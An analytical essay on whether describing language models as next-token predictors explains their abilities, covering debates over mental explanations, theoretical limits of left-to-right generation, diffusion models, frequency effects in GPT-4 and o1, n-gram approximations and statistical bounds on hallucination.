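In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks people who point to extra training overlook a simpler mistake, which is to confuse what shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution optimised humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about how to have children. A monk can even use a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction to take a vow of celibacy. So we can't infer from the training objective that a model's internal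 steps consist of looking up which token tends to follow which.

Alexander admits that the analogy is "slightly off". He describes two nested processes of optimisation. For people, the outer process is evolution and the inner one is learning within a lifetime, which he thinks works mainly by predicting the next sensory input (predictive coding). For language models, the outer process is companies seeking profit and the inner one is next-token prediction. Reproduction therefore corresponds to profit, and next-token prediction corresponds to predicting sensory input. The mismatch matters because evolution gets its feedback over a lifetime, which leaves plenty of room for thoughts that have nothing to do with reproduction. Training measures the error at every token, so one might expect its objective to shape the computation much more closely.

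The corrected analogy is fairer, but it depends on a theory of the brain, and one can accept that theory without thinking that prediction is all a brain does. Alexander also claims that a person is a predictor at any level where a language model is one, but this isn't true of outputs. A model outputs a prediction, which a few lines of code then turn into text, whereas a person outputs speech and movement, and any predictions stay in the brain. A defender of Alexander could reply that this is only a difference of interface, like the difference between writing and speaking, which may be right but needs an argument.

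The analogy is still a useful reminder that the training objective doesn't determine the mechanism, so researchers have to look inside the model to find it. Alexander cites an Anthropic study that found Claude's method for predicting line breaks involved curves in a six-dimensional space. He also suggests that a model's inside "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours". This suggestion goes beyond the analogy, which can't show what researchers would find.

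### Why prediction can be harder than writing

People who say that a model "only" predicts text often take prediction to be easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that it can be harder than writing the text in the first place:

- Premise 1: Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the actual next token, whatever determined that token.
- Premise 2: Writers often don't have to work out what they write, because they copy it from an instrument, report an event, or make a slip without meaning to.
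- Conclusion: Predicting a text well can take more ability than writing it, so the ability of human writers is no ceiling on what training rewards.

For example, a chemist reports that a reaction yielded 43 per cent because that is what the scales showed. A reader who wants to predict the number from the description of the method has to know a lot of chemistry. Or suppose a tired student writes that 7 × 8 = 54. The student only had to slip. To give 54 a fairly high probability, a predictor has to know which slips are common, and it should still give the most to 56. (Text that lists large numbers with their prime factors is an extreme case.)

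Both premises are true and the conclusion follows, but it concerns what training rewards when capacity is unlimited, and real networks have limited capacity. Suppose a model can't do the chemistry and spreads its probability evenly over forty plausible yields. Its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 40, or about 3.7, while a perfect chemist's would be zero. If the article is 5,000 tokens long, the model could get the same total reduction by lowering its loss on each of the other tokens by about 0.0007. A network with limited capacity may well gain more from predicting the ordinary words better and continuing to guess the yield. Similarly, a person would need superhuman powers to foresee every detail of what they were about to see and hear, but ordinary perception doesn't require such powers.

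A model's writing may also not show everything it can predict. If a model is very good at predicting a tired student, it will continue the student's homework by writing the wrong answer 54 about as often as the student would. It may have the information needed to do better, but someone reading the homework wouldn't notice.

So the argument refutes the common inference that a model trained only to predict text can only have learned something shallow. It is a weaker case for a higher level of explanation than it looks, because it is still about the training objective and doesn't show which of the rewarded abilities a network acquired.

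### When is a mental explanation redundant?

Suppose a chatbot solves a logic puzzle and a user says it reasoned. A sceptic answers that it was only predicting tokens, so there is no need to mention reasoning. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set two conditions for this kind of debunking to work. The sceptic's explanation must compete with the user's, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must be the better explanation.

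Next-token prediction is often compatible with other descriptions of what a model does, such as reasoning. Training on a broad body of text involves many different tasks. Filling in the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is next-token prediction, and it is also a small exercise in logic. A network might fill it in correctly by remembering the phrase or by drawing the inference, and in either case it has learned to predict the token.

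The sceptic's explanation, that a language model is just predicting the next token, is simpler, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that it would have fitted any other output equally well. They compare it with explaining all human behaviour as matter in motion, which is true but doesn't predict any particular behaviour.

A higher-level explanation can be useful if it makes predictions that could fail. Take the story that psychologists use to test whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it? Whether a model answers "basket" or "box", we can say that its answer had a high probability. The claim that the model keeps track of what Sally has seen is easier to prove wrong, because it implies that the answer should change to "box" if Sally watches Anne through a window, and stay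 the same if we only change the names. As Millière and Buckner recount, one researcher found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on tests of this kind, and another then found that small changes to the stories made its performance much worse. GPT-3 is far too old for these results to tell us about today's models, but they show that evidence can count against the higher-level claim.

Defenders of mental explanations can lose this advantage if they excuse every failure. Grzankowski and colleagues warn against treating every failure as proof that a capacity is missing, and they are right that people with a capacity also fail. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's Ark. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, his son needs an operation, and the surgeon says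 "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the story said that the mother had died. The comparison with the Ark is reasonable, but if each success counts as evidence of understanding and each failure is excused, "it understands" will explain any result in retrospect, just as "it predicts tokens" does.

An explanation that excuses a model's mistake needs separate evidence. Language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and colleagues attribute this to tokens, because a model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. One can test this by typing the word with spaces between the letters. If the model then counts correctly, the tokens are a good excuse for the original mistake.

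Somebody who thought of the model as a clever person would not have expected the strawberry mistake, but a description in terms of tokens predicts it. This counts against Piper's claim that, for almost any task on a computer, the best way to predict Claude is to ask what a very smart and motivated human would do. She does have good examples. Claude found and installed GPT-2 for her within five minutes, and while she worked on something else, it read a screenshot of an error message and repaired her modified video game. Knowing that Claude was predicting tokens would not have helped anyone foresee any of that. One of her readers still called the rule hyperbolic, and it does seem to work best for tasks that resemble a programmer's ordinary work.

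Her examples also involve more than a model, because Claude could open files, run commands and see the results. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes such tools as changing the system but not the predictor. Anyone explaining the repaired game would have to mention the tools as well as the network.

A more ambitious debunking argument is that the way a language model was trained rules out any mental explanation of what it does. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model's text can't be based on a model of the reader's mind, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network could have learned to represent what readers think and want anyway. This is especially plausible when later training rewards answers that people prefer, because a network that represented their wishes could score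 higher. But showing that a particular network does this would require examining it.

### An incomplete description is not a mind

Someone can reject the conditional-probability view as incomplete and still deny that language models think. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which is "just" a strip of two metals that bends with temperature. Its response to temperature is also regular enough to measure and plot, and an engineer who wants to heat a house needs that plot more than the physics of metals. Nobody thinks the thermostat has a mind. Similarly, researchers might discover that a network tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural. That would explain some of its output at a higher level than token probabilities, but it would not be evidence of consciousness.

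Keller and Eisenmann (2026) are similarly cautious in *Understanding Large Language Models*. They reject simple reductionist arguments against AI cognition but insist on the differences between people and language models. Grzankowski and colleagues go further, with a position they call modest inflationism. People readily speak of what a chatbot believes or wants, and Grzankowski and colleagues treat this habit as evidence that it does have beliefs and wants, though science could overturn that evidence. They also use undemanding accounts of belief, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, in which a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. If a network has such states, they say, it has at least a minimal form of belief.

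They acknowledge the obvious objection that this makes the claim true by definition. They answer that Fodor's conditions pick out something genuinely mental, even if human belief involves more. But sceptics dispute this, and repeating it won't persuade them. An experiment could decide only whether the network contains states with the right causal role, and researchers can investigate that without first agreeing on what to call those states.

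Proponents of this case concede a good deal to sceptics about consciousness. When a chatbot writes that it is in pain, its training text fully explains the sentence, because that text is full of people describing their pain. Here this explanation does compete with the explanation that the chatbot feels pain, since we would expect the model to write such sentences whether or not it felt anything.

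## What the chain rule permits and what it rules out

Whether computing next-token probabilities rules out any ability is partly a question for mathematics.

Suppose a box holds ten cards. Four have the phrase "red fox" on them, one has "red hen" and five have "old hen". Someone draws a card and reads it aloud, so both words are fixed before the person says the first. A next-token sampler can produce the same phrases at the same rates without any cards. It gives "red" and "old" a probability of 0.5 each. After "red", it gives "fox" a probability of 0.8 and "hen" 0.2. After "old", it gives "hen" a probability of 1. The phrase "red fox" then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches four cards in ten.

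The same method works for anything that produces finite texts. The probability of a token after some opening is the total probability of all texts that begin with the opening followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all texts that begin with the opening. Every distribution over sequences therefore has a next-token predictor that reproduces it, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. This includes a chess champion's moves in written notation and a novelist's letters. If a process always gives the same answer, the probabilities are 0 and 1, which a softmax can approach as closely as one likes.

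So saying that a language model computes next-token probabilities doesn't rule out any input-output behaviour. Any limit on what the model can do must come from something else, such as the size of the network, its training or the time it has to compute.

### A table and an adder

The two earlier ways of adding, a table of sums and carrying the one, also work for three-digit numbers. Suppose two programs complete "478 + 256 =" with four digits. The first looks up the answer in a table with a row for every pair of numbers from 000 to 999, which makes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 rows. The second adds digit by digit, using one rule for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 rules. It starts on the right with 8 + 6 = 14, so it records 4 and carries 1. Next, 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so it records 3 and carries 1. Finally, 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and it prints 0734.

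Both programs give "0" a probability of 1 after the equals sign, then "7", "3" and "4", and they agree on the other 999,999 sums too. Their conditional probabilities are identical, but damage would reveal the difference in mechanism. Deleting a row of the table spoils one sum. Deleting the adder's rule for 8 + 6 with no carry spoils all 10,000 sums in which the first number ends in 8 and the second in 6, and others where these digits meet further left. The adder could also handle four-digit numbers with the same 200 rules, whereas the table would need 100 million rows. (How a trained network adds is a question for experiments on its inside.)

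Addition also shows why writing from left to right can be difficult. The first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the question, since 499 + 500 is 0999 but 499 + 501 is 1000. The adder therefore has to finish the sum before it prints anything. That takes little computation for addition, but for some tasks nobody knows a feasible way to finish the work before writing the first symbol.

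### Printing the answer before the working

A program can pick two prime numbers, multiply them and print the product followed by its factors, such as "11413 = 101 × 113". This is fast even when the primes have hundreds of digits, because computers can find and multiply large primes quickly. A left-to-right sampler has to print the product first. Even if it reaches the equals sign, it must factor the number to know which digit comes next. The correct digit has a conditional probability of 1, but no one knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find it when both primes are large and random. Much of cryptography relies on this difficulty, although nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist.

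A language model's probabilities depend only on the text so far, so the sampler can't choose the primes in advance and remember them unless they are in the text. The software saves some vectors from earlier steps to avoid repeating work, but it could recompute all of them from the text, so these vectors add no record of the primes.

The chain rule guarantees that the conditional probabilities exist, but not that anyone can compute them in a reasonable time. Lin, Jaech and colleagues, in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021), studied models that compute each next-symbol probability in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. Such models can't represent a distribution whose next-symbol probabilities are hard to compute. This limit holds however much data and training the models get, unless their number of parameters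 grows faster than any fixed power of the length.

The example of a number followed by its factors comes from Gabriel Wu's 2023 post *theoretical limitations of autoregressive models*. Wu also points out that some tasks that look just as hard are feasible, such as printing a random prime with a given number of digits. To choose each digit, a program can complete the number at random, repeating until the result is prime, and then print only the next digit of that prime. This doesn't take long, because about one in 230 numbers with a hundred digits is prime. The program draws each digit with the right probability without computing that probability, which would require counting primes.

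### When does an efficient sampler exist?

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) describes exactly which distributions an efficient left-to-right sampler can produce. The sampler can use a separate circuit for every position, with any architecture and any training, as long as each circuit's size is polynomial in the length of the text. Each circuit can reread all the text so far and, like Wu's program, only has to draw the next token, not compute its probability. The paper measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a language model is the amount by which the average loss on whole texts exceeds the lowest possible loss.

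Their criterion is about how random a text looks to someone with limited computing power. Take a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can tell from coin tosses. If the seed has 128 bits and the string has a million, there are at most 2¹²⁸ possible strings, so the true uncertainty (the entropy) is at most 128 bits. But to an observer with limited computing power who has read part of the string, the next bit still looks like a coin toss, so the apparent uncertainty adds up to a million bits.

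This apparent uncertainty is called next-block pseudoentropy. To define it, we replace the real next token at each position with a random substitute that is as unpredictable as possible, provided that no feasible test could spot the replacement given the text so far. The pseudoentropy is the total uncertainty of these substitutes. An efficient left-to-right sampler with a small error exists if this total is close to the true entropy of the text, but not if it is much larger. Arnon and colleagues prove a precise version of this, building on a 2012 result by Vadhan and Zheng. Their proof covers even circuits chosen with full knowledge of the target, so a better training method can't get round the limit.

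A sampler can easily print a pseudorandom string if it can store the seed in private memory. Arnon and colleagues show that a sampler with k bits of private memory can be replaced by one without it, whose circuits are about 2ᵏ times larger. At each step, the new sampler simulates the old one many times, keeps the simulations that match the text so far, and uses them to estimate what the memory probably contains. The factor is about a thousand for 10 bits, so the memory hardly matters, but it is about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128 bits. Arnon and colleagues also prove that estimating the memory's contents from independent samples takes a number of samples proportional to 2ᵏ, but this doesn't rule out a smaller circuit that works in some other way.

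Many of today's chatbots write out reasoning before the answer, and the user may not see it. The model still writes the full text from left to right, but the reasoning serves as private memory for the visible answer. A model could write down two primes there, multiply them step by step, and then answer with the product followed by its factors. If it has a tool for running code, it could also use a short program. So the difficulty in the prime-number example limits a model that must answer at once much more than one that can reason first.

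### Other conditional probabilities

Next-token probabilities are only some of the conditional probabilities that a model's distribution determines. For example, it also determines how likely a line is to begin with "the", given that the line has exactly twelve syllables and ends in "time". In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that computing such probabilities exactly is intractable in general, even if every next-token probability is easy to compute.

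The proof uses a model that writes a random 0 or 1 for each variable in a logical formula. If these values make the formula true, the text ends, and otherwise the model adds one more symbol before it stops. Computing each next-token probability takes at most a quick check of the formula. But the probability that the text is the shorter length equals the share of all possible assignments of 0s and 1s that make the formula true. For "A or B, but not both", this is 2 out of 4. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments, and no one knows a general way to count those that make the formula true in a reasonable time. Filling a gap before a given ending is hard for the same reason, and a similar argument shows that finding the most probable text is hard too.

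Asking a chatbot for a twelve-syllable line ending in "time" avoids this calculation. The request is part of the preceding text, so the model just continues it, and nothing guarantees that the line will fit. Pachet and Roy think their theorems explain why models often miss by a syllable, but a proof that the worst cases are intractable doesn't show that a line of verse is one of them.

### What a low loss guarantees

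Another mathematical argument against left-to-right generation is that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of containing at least one mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that a model that predicts this accurately may still have learned a good plan, and that extra software could check the text and go back after a mistake. The calculation also assumes that only one answer is right, which is rarely true of an essay.

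Whether errors grow with text length depends on whether the network can represent the true distribution. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that if some setting of the parameters gives exactly the true distribution, the error on whole texts shrinks as training data increases, at a rate that doesn't depend on their length. If no setting does, training can produce a model whose error exceeds the best available model's by a factor that grows in proportion to length. Any objective that adds up losses token by token has this problem. No real network is likely to represent all human writing exactly, so the second case seems more relevant, though how large the error is on actual text is an empirical question.

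More encouragingly, Cao and Vempala prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that minimising the next-token loss produces a model whose output no test up to a given size can reliably detect, even though training never uses the tests. Each test reads some real text and the next k tokens, and tries to detect whether those k tokens came from the model. A test could be a small network that checks each line of a derivation.

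The proof shows how to use a successful test to lower the loss. If the test flags the model's text more often than real text, making the flagged continuations less probable improves the predictions. A slightly larger network has room for both the original model and the test, so it could make this correction itself. The next step is therefore to train networks of two neighbouring sizes. For a test that reads ten tokens and flags the model's text at a rate ten percentage points higher, the correction would lower the average loss per token by at least 0.1² ÷ (4 × 10) = 0.00025. If the larger network doesn't improve on the smaller one by this much, no such test exists for the smaller one. If it does, the comparison is repeated at larger sizes, which can't go on forever because the loss can't keep falling by this much. With a suitably random starting size, the first two sizes are enough at least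 nine times out of ten.

The number of units the network needs grows as a fixed power of k and doesn't depend on the length of the document. But the theorem applies to recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a working memory forward, and doesn't cover transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each network size, measured on the true distribution rather than a finite sample, which actual training isn't guaranteed to do.

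The guaranteed model may also be extremely slow. In the example with ten tokens and ten percentage points, the bound on its running time includes 10,240 raised to a power proportional to 1,000. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the prime-number example. It covers such text because a small test can check two factors by multiplying them, but it allows the model an impractical amount of time to find them.

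### What training finds

Extra tokens can make up for a very simple network. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, studied linear predictors, which score each possible token by a weighted sum over the tokens so far and choose the highest. In one step, such a predictor can't even compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits a and b is 1. With one token of working, it can:

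- First, write c = 1 if a + b is at least 2, and c = 0 otherwise.
- Then answer 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

If both bits are 1, then c is 1 and the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is the correct answer. One can break any efficient computer program into steps like these and write one token for each. Malach proves that a linear predictor trained on texts that include all these steps will learn to approximate what the program computes.

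He also trained a network without attention layers on worked solutions to multiplication problems with four-digit numbers. It got 96.9 per cent of new problems exactly right, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 5.3 per cent in another team's test. The experiment shows how much a simple network can gain from training on the intermediate steps, although current systems are far ahead of GPT-4.

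But someone has to supply those steps. In Malach's proof, the training texts come from a linear predictor that already carries out the program. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ordinary writing, which leaves out most intermediate steps, is enough to teach the computation.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found a simple task on which next-token training fails. Several paths lead away from a starting point, and the model has to write the path to a given goal. Suppose the links are 7→12, 12→45, 7→31 and 31→88, given in shuffled order, the start is 7 and the goal is 88. The answer is 7, 31, 88, which a person can easily find by working backwards from 88.

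During training, however, the model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each later one. Once it has 7 and 31, it only has to look up the link that starts with 31. It learns this shortcut quickly, and then only the choice of 31 over 12 can train it to work backwards. The backward search is hard to learn from that single token because every step must be correct to get the token right, so a partly correct method improves the prediction very little.

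Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 of these puzzles, including GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different design. The networks learned the training puzzles perfectly. On new puzzles with the same number and length of paths, they did about as well as picking a path at random, which is right half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, wherever it led.

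The networks did much better when trained to write the path backwards from the goal. In another experiment, they had to predict the whole path without seeing its earlier tokens. They usually failed, but on some of the easier puzzles they learned to solve new cases. So at least for those puzzles, the same kind of network can represent the right conditional probabilities, even though standard next-token training doesn't produce them.

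This is consistent with Malach's theorem, because the training texts did not include the backward search before the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories, where an author may have to invent a character's past before writing the conflict that depends on it. They didn't test this. Their networks were small by current standards and trained on a single kind of puzzle, so the experiment doesn't prove that today's models can't look ahead.

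### Writing in a different order

The prime-number task becomes easy if a sampler can write the factors first and then insert the product in front of them. In 2019, Stern and colleagues built the Insertion Transformer, which can insert tokens anywhere, and Arnon and colleagues analyse samplers of this kind. Writing from right to left would also work for the primes. No fixed order works for pseudorandom strings, but Arnon and colleagues construct a generator whose strings an insertion sampler can produce. The sampler writes random bits that encode the seed and uses them to compute the rest of the string. It then inserts another random bit before or after each of the original ones, so that the finished string doesn't show which bits it wrote first.

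Insertion has limits too. If some functions are extremely hard to invert, an insertion sampler without private memory can't efficiently produce some texts that an ordinary program can. The proof uses tokens that get longer as the text does, and Arnon and colleagues don't know whether this is necessary.

Diffusion language models, which attracted much research in 2025 and 2026, don't write from left to right either. In a common design, the text starts as a row of blanks. The network computes probabilities for every blank, the software fills in some of them, and the network runs again on the partly filled text. The network can use the words on both sides of a blank, and the software may fill in the ninth word before the second.

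The chain rule still matters when such a model fills several blanks at once. Suppose two blanks should become "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. If the software draws both words at the same time from their separate probabilities, half the results will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". The software can avoid this by filling one blank and running the network again before filling the other, so that the second word depends on the first. This follows the chain rule, which works equally well whichever blank comes first.

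The finished texts have next-token probabilities, as all texts do, but the diffusion model doesn't write by sampling from them. If it can produce a coherent essay, then writing one doesn't require predicting the next token. The model does still compute the probabilities of missing words given the visible ones, but if the conditional-probability view is broadened to include this, it no longer explains why either kind of model writes well.

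Filling many blanks at once saves time but may limit a model's reasoning. The essay *Perfect diffusion is TC0* separates "wide" computations, whose steps can all happen at the same time, from "deep" ones, whose steps must wait for earlier results. A left-to-right model that writes 1,000 tokens runs its network 1,000 times in a row, and each run can build on the tokens already written. A diffusion model that fills in the same text in 20 rounds has only 20 sequential runs in which to build on earlier results.

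A next-token predictor can also generate the parts of a text out of order. Arnon and colleagues describe a simulation by Yang and colleagues (2026) in which a left-to-right model writes pairs of positions and tokens, and further processing turns the pairs into the finished text. For the earlier example, the model could write "third: 113, second: 101, first: 11413". Arnon and colleagues exclude this method because their samplers must print the finished text directly. But the model in the simulation still predicts one token after another, so the obstacle in the prime-number task is having to print the product before the factors, not next-token prediction itself.

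## Which successes and failures the training objective predicts

Knowing what training rewarded might help predict which questions a language model will get wrong. The fact that it computes next-token probabilities doesn't help, because these can represent any behaviour. A base model, for example, has learned to predict human writing, and this could affect its accuracy even on tasks with a single correct answer, such as decoding a cipher.

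In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived predictions of this kind and tested them. Autoregression here means predicting each token from the ones before it. They took the method partly from biology, where one can predict an animal's abilities from how it lives, without examining its brain. For example, Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds and finds them months later, so one would expect it to have a good spatial memory. In tests it does beat the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried seeds.

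McCoy and colleagues expected a language model's accuracy to depend on how common the task is in the training text and on how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less. They predicted all three effects even between tasks of equal complexity.

### Why a likely answer should be easier

The prediction about common tasks rests on practice, because neural networks generally do better with more examples. The prediction about likely answers follows from Bayes' rule, a basic identity of probability:

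P(answer | input) is proportional to P(input | answer) × P(answer)

One simple cipher moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "code" becomes "pbqr" and "come" becomes "pbzr". Someone encodes the odd sentence "Well, if they don't code, so be it" and asks a model to decode it. For a perfect decoder, P(input | answer) is 1 for the sentence with "code" and 0 for the one with "come", so it doesn't matter that "come" is better English. For a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly, these probabilities might in effect be 0.9 and 0.02. If "come" is a hundred times as likely as "code" in such a sentence, multiplying each probability by the word's relative likelihood gives a ratio of 0.9 to 2, so "come" gets 69 per cent of the probability.

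In 2023, GPT-4 made mistakes like this. It decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and replaced "otters" with "others" in a sentence about whom to collaborate with. On sentences that McCoy and colleagues had altered this way, both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 wrote the more likely word more often than the correct one.

### GPT-4 on common and rare tasks

McCoy and colleagues tested the two models on eleven tasks and mostly asked for the answer without written reasoning. To vary the probability of the answer, they took 100 sentences from an online news service, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words of the altered sentences. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

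| What varied | Common or likely version | Accuracy | Rare or unlikely version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher to decode | shift of 1 | 82% | shift of 2 | 2% |
| Formula to apply | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Order for sorting words | alphabetical | 80% | reverse alphabetical | 32% |
| Answer when decoding a shift of 13 | ordinary sentence | 51% | shuffled words | 13% |
| Answer when reversing a list of words | ordinary sentence | 97% | shuffled words | 53% |

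The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so worked examples of it are common on the web. In shift ciphers, a shift of 3 is common because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 13 because people on online forums use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and fewer than 3 per cent with any of the other 22 shifts.

Sorting numbers is a useful control. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, whereas it mentions alphabetical order some 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, with 82 and 80 per cent accuracy. The probability of the input had a weaker effect, as predicted. GPT-4 encoded likely sentences with 21 per cent accuracy and unlikely ones with 11 per cent.

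GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which doesn't fully fit the prediction because 13 was by far the most common shift in the sample of web text that McCoy and colleagues examined. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents. This is possible but hard to check because OpenAI has not released that text.

The experiments support the claim that rare tasks and unlikely answers are harder for these models. McCoy and colleagues explicitly don't claim that such tasks are impossible, and in their tests GPT-4 correctly reversed more than half of the lists whose correct answer was a meaningless string of words. Such a string is extremely improbable as English, so P(answer) can't explain why GPT-4 produced it. The string becomes probable only given the list and the request to reverse it.

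Bayes' rule therefore helps to separate what the objective explains from what it doesn't. P(answer) explains why a model tends towards ordinary English when it is unsure. P(input | answer) depends on knowing how to reverse a list or shift a letter, and the objective explains only that training rewards a network for having this knowledge. McCoy and colleagues don't assume that a model computes the two factors separately, so *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes their work as computational-level analysis, which describes the problem a system has to solve but not the steps it takes to solve it.

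### A model trained to reason

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in preview in September 2024, to write out hidden reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the experiment on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

Most of the difference between common and rare tasks disappeared with o1. GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76 per cent accuracy, and from the second letters with 3 per cent. o1 scored 100 and 99.9 per cent. Scores this high can hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order.

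The probability of the answer still strongly affected o1's accuracy on ciphers, which ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length, which tended to be greater when the correct answer was unlikely. o1 also wrote far more reasoning when forming acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although it got nearly all of both right. Reasoning length is therefore a useful measure for stronger models, because it can reveal differences in difficulty that accuracy no longer shows. The percentages come from a two-year-old preview and don't indicate how large the effect is in 2026 systems. A model that can run code could decode any shift cipher with a few lines of Python.

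McCoy and colleagues consider the results consistent with their approach because o1's training rewarded both correct reasoning and, presumably, text prediction. Training on reasoning would explain the improvement, and training on text prediction would explain the remaining errors. This is plausible, but it makes the approach harder to test, because researchers can attribute every success to one objective and every failure to the other unless they say beforehand how strong each effect should be.

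### Do people make the same mistakes?

People also do better on likely material. Most English speakers recite the alphabet faster forwards than backwards, and proofreaders overlook a wrong word where they expect the right one. The argument from Bayes' rule applies to anyone who is unsure of a message's wording but knows which wordings are common, such as a pharmacist reading bad handwriting. GPT-4's preference for "own" over "owl" is therefore weak evidence that it differs from a person. It is also weak evidence for the conditional-probability view, since a reader who was never trained to predict tokens can make the same mistake.

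GPT-4's fall in accuracy from 82 to 2 per cent between shifts of 1 and 2 is much less humanlike. Somebody who can move each letter back by one place can do it twice, even if it takes longer. Either GPT-4 had not learned a general method for shifting letters, or it had one but could not carry it out without writing down the steps. We can't tell which from accuracy alone. The gap isn't a permanent feature of systems first trained to predict text, since o1 did well on rare tasks.

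### How far short phrases go

A stricter version of the view would be that a model's probabilities mostly reproduce the statistics of short phrases. This makes a prediction about every token, which Nguyen (2024) tested in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*. He built sets of simple rules from n-gram statistics of the training text. A rule of this general kind might take the last three tokens and predict the token that most often followed them.

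The most probable token under Nguyen's statistical rules matched the transformer's in 79 per cent of cases on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and in 68 per cent on Wikipedia. These figures are high for such simple rules, so we should be cautious about attributing deep understanding to a model because it completes a familiar phrase. Nguyen also found that transformers learn simpler statistical rules early in training and more complex ones later.

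The rules match the transformer less reliably over longer stretches of text. If each token on Wikipedia had an independent 68 per cent chance of a match, the two would agree on twenty successive tokens about once in 2,200 tries. Real matches probably cluster, so full agreement would be more common than that, but a single different token can reverse the meaning of a sentence or spoil a calculation. The rules and the transformer can also agree on the most likely token while assigning different probabilities. And we still have to explain why the transformer's prediction fits one rule in one context and a different rule in another.

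In some of the remaining 21 and 32 per cent of cases, the transformer may be using the wider context in a way that the rules miss. In others it may have learned the statistics badly, so these cases are not automatically signs of intelligence. Telling them apart would require checking whether the transformer's choice was better than the rule's.

### Why false statements are predictable

Statistical arguments do better at explaining hallucinations, the fluent false statements that language models produce. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that when three popular models were asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, none gave the correct title or year.

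The paper connects such errors to the easier-looking task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model can be used as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than some threshold probability and rejects it otherwise. For example, a person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and we can set the threshold at 1/364. In the test, half the items are the right date and the other half are the wrong dates in equal numbers, so each wrong date makes up 1/728 of the test. The classifier accepts a wrong date only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/364, which is more than twice that date's share of the test. So a model that accepts false statements must generate them at more than twice the rate at which these mistakes occur in the test.

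A model can avoid accepting wrong dates by giving them all low probabilities. But if it has no idea which date is right, it must give the right one a low probability too. If it spreads the probability evenly over the year and names a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. It can avoid falsehoods only by declining to name a date.

How often should this happen? Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had earlier proved a lower bound for models that are calibrated. Roughly, this means that among statements to which the model gives a certain probability, the average frequency in real text matches that probability. *Innovation* (2026) restates the bound in this form:

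hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − a small correction

The missing mass is the probability that the next fact in fresh text is one that never occurred in the training data. If it is 20 per cent for birthdays, a calibrated model must assign about 20 per cent of its probability to birthdays that weren't in its training data. It can't tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to falsehoods. The proof assumes that the unseen facts follow no pattern from which the model could work them out, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums.

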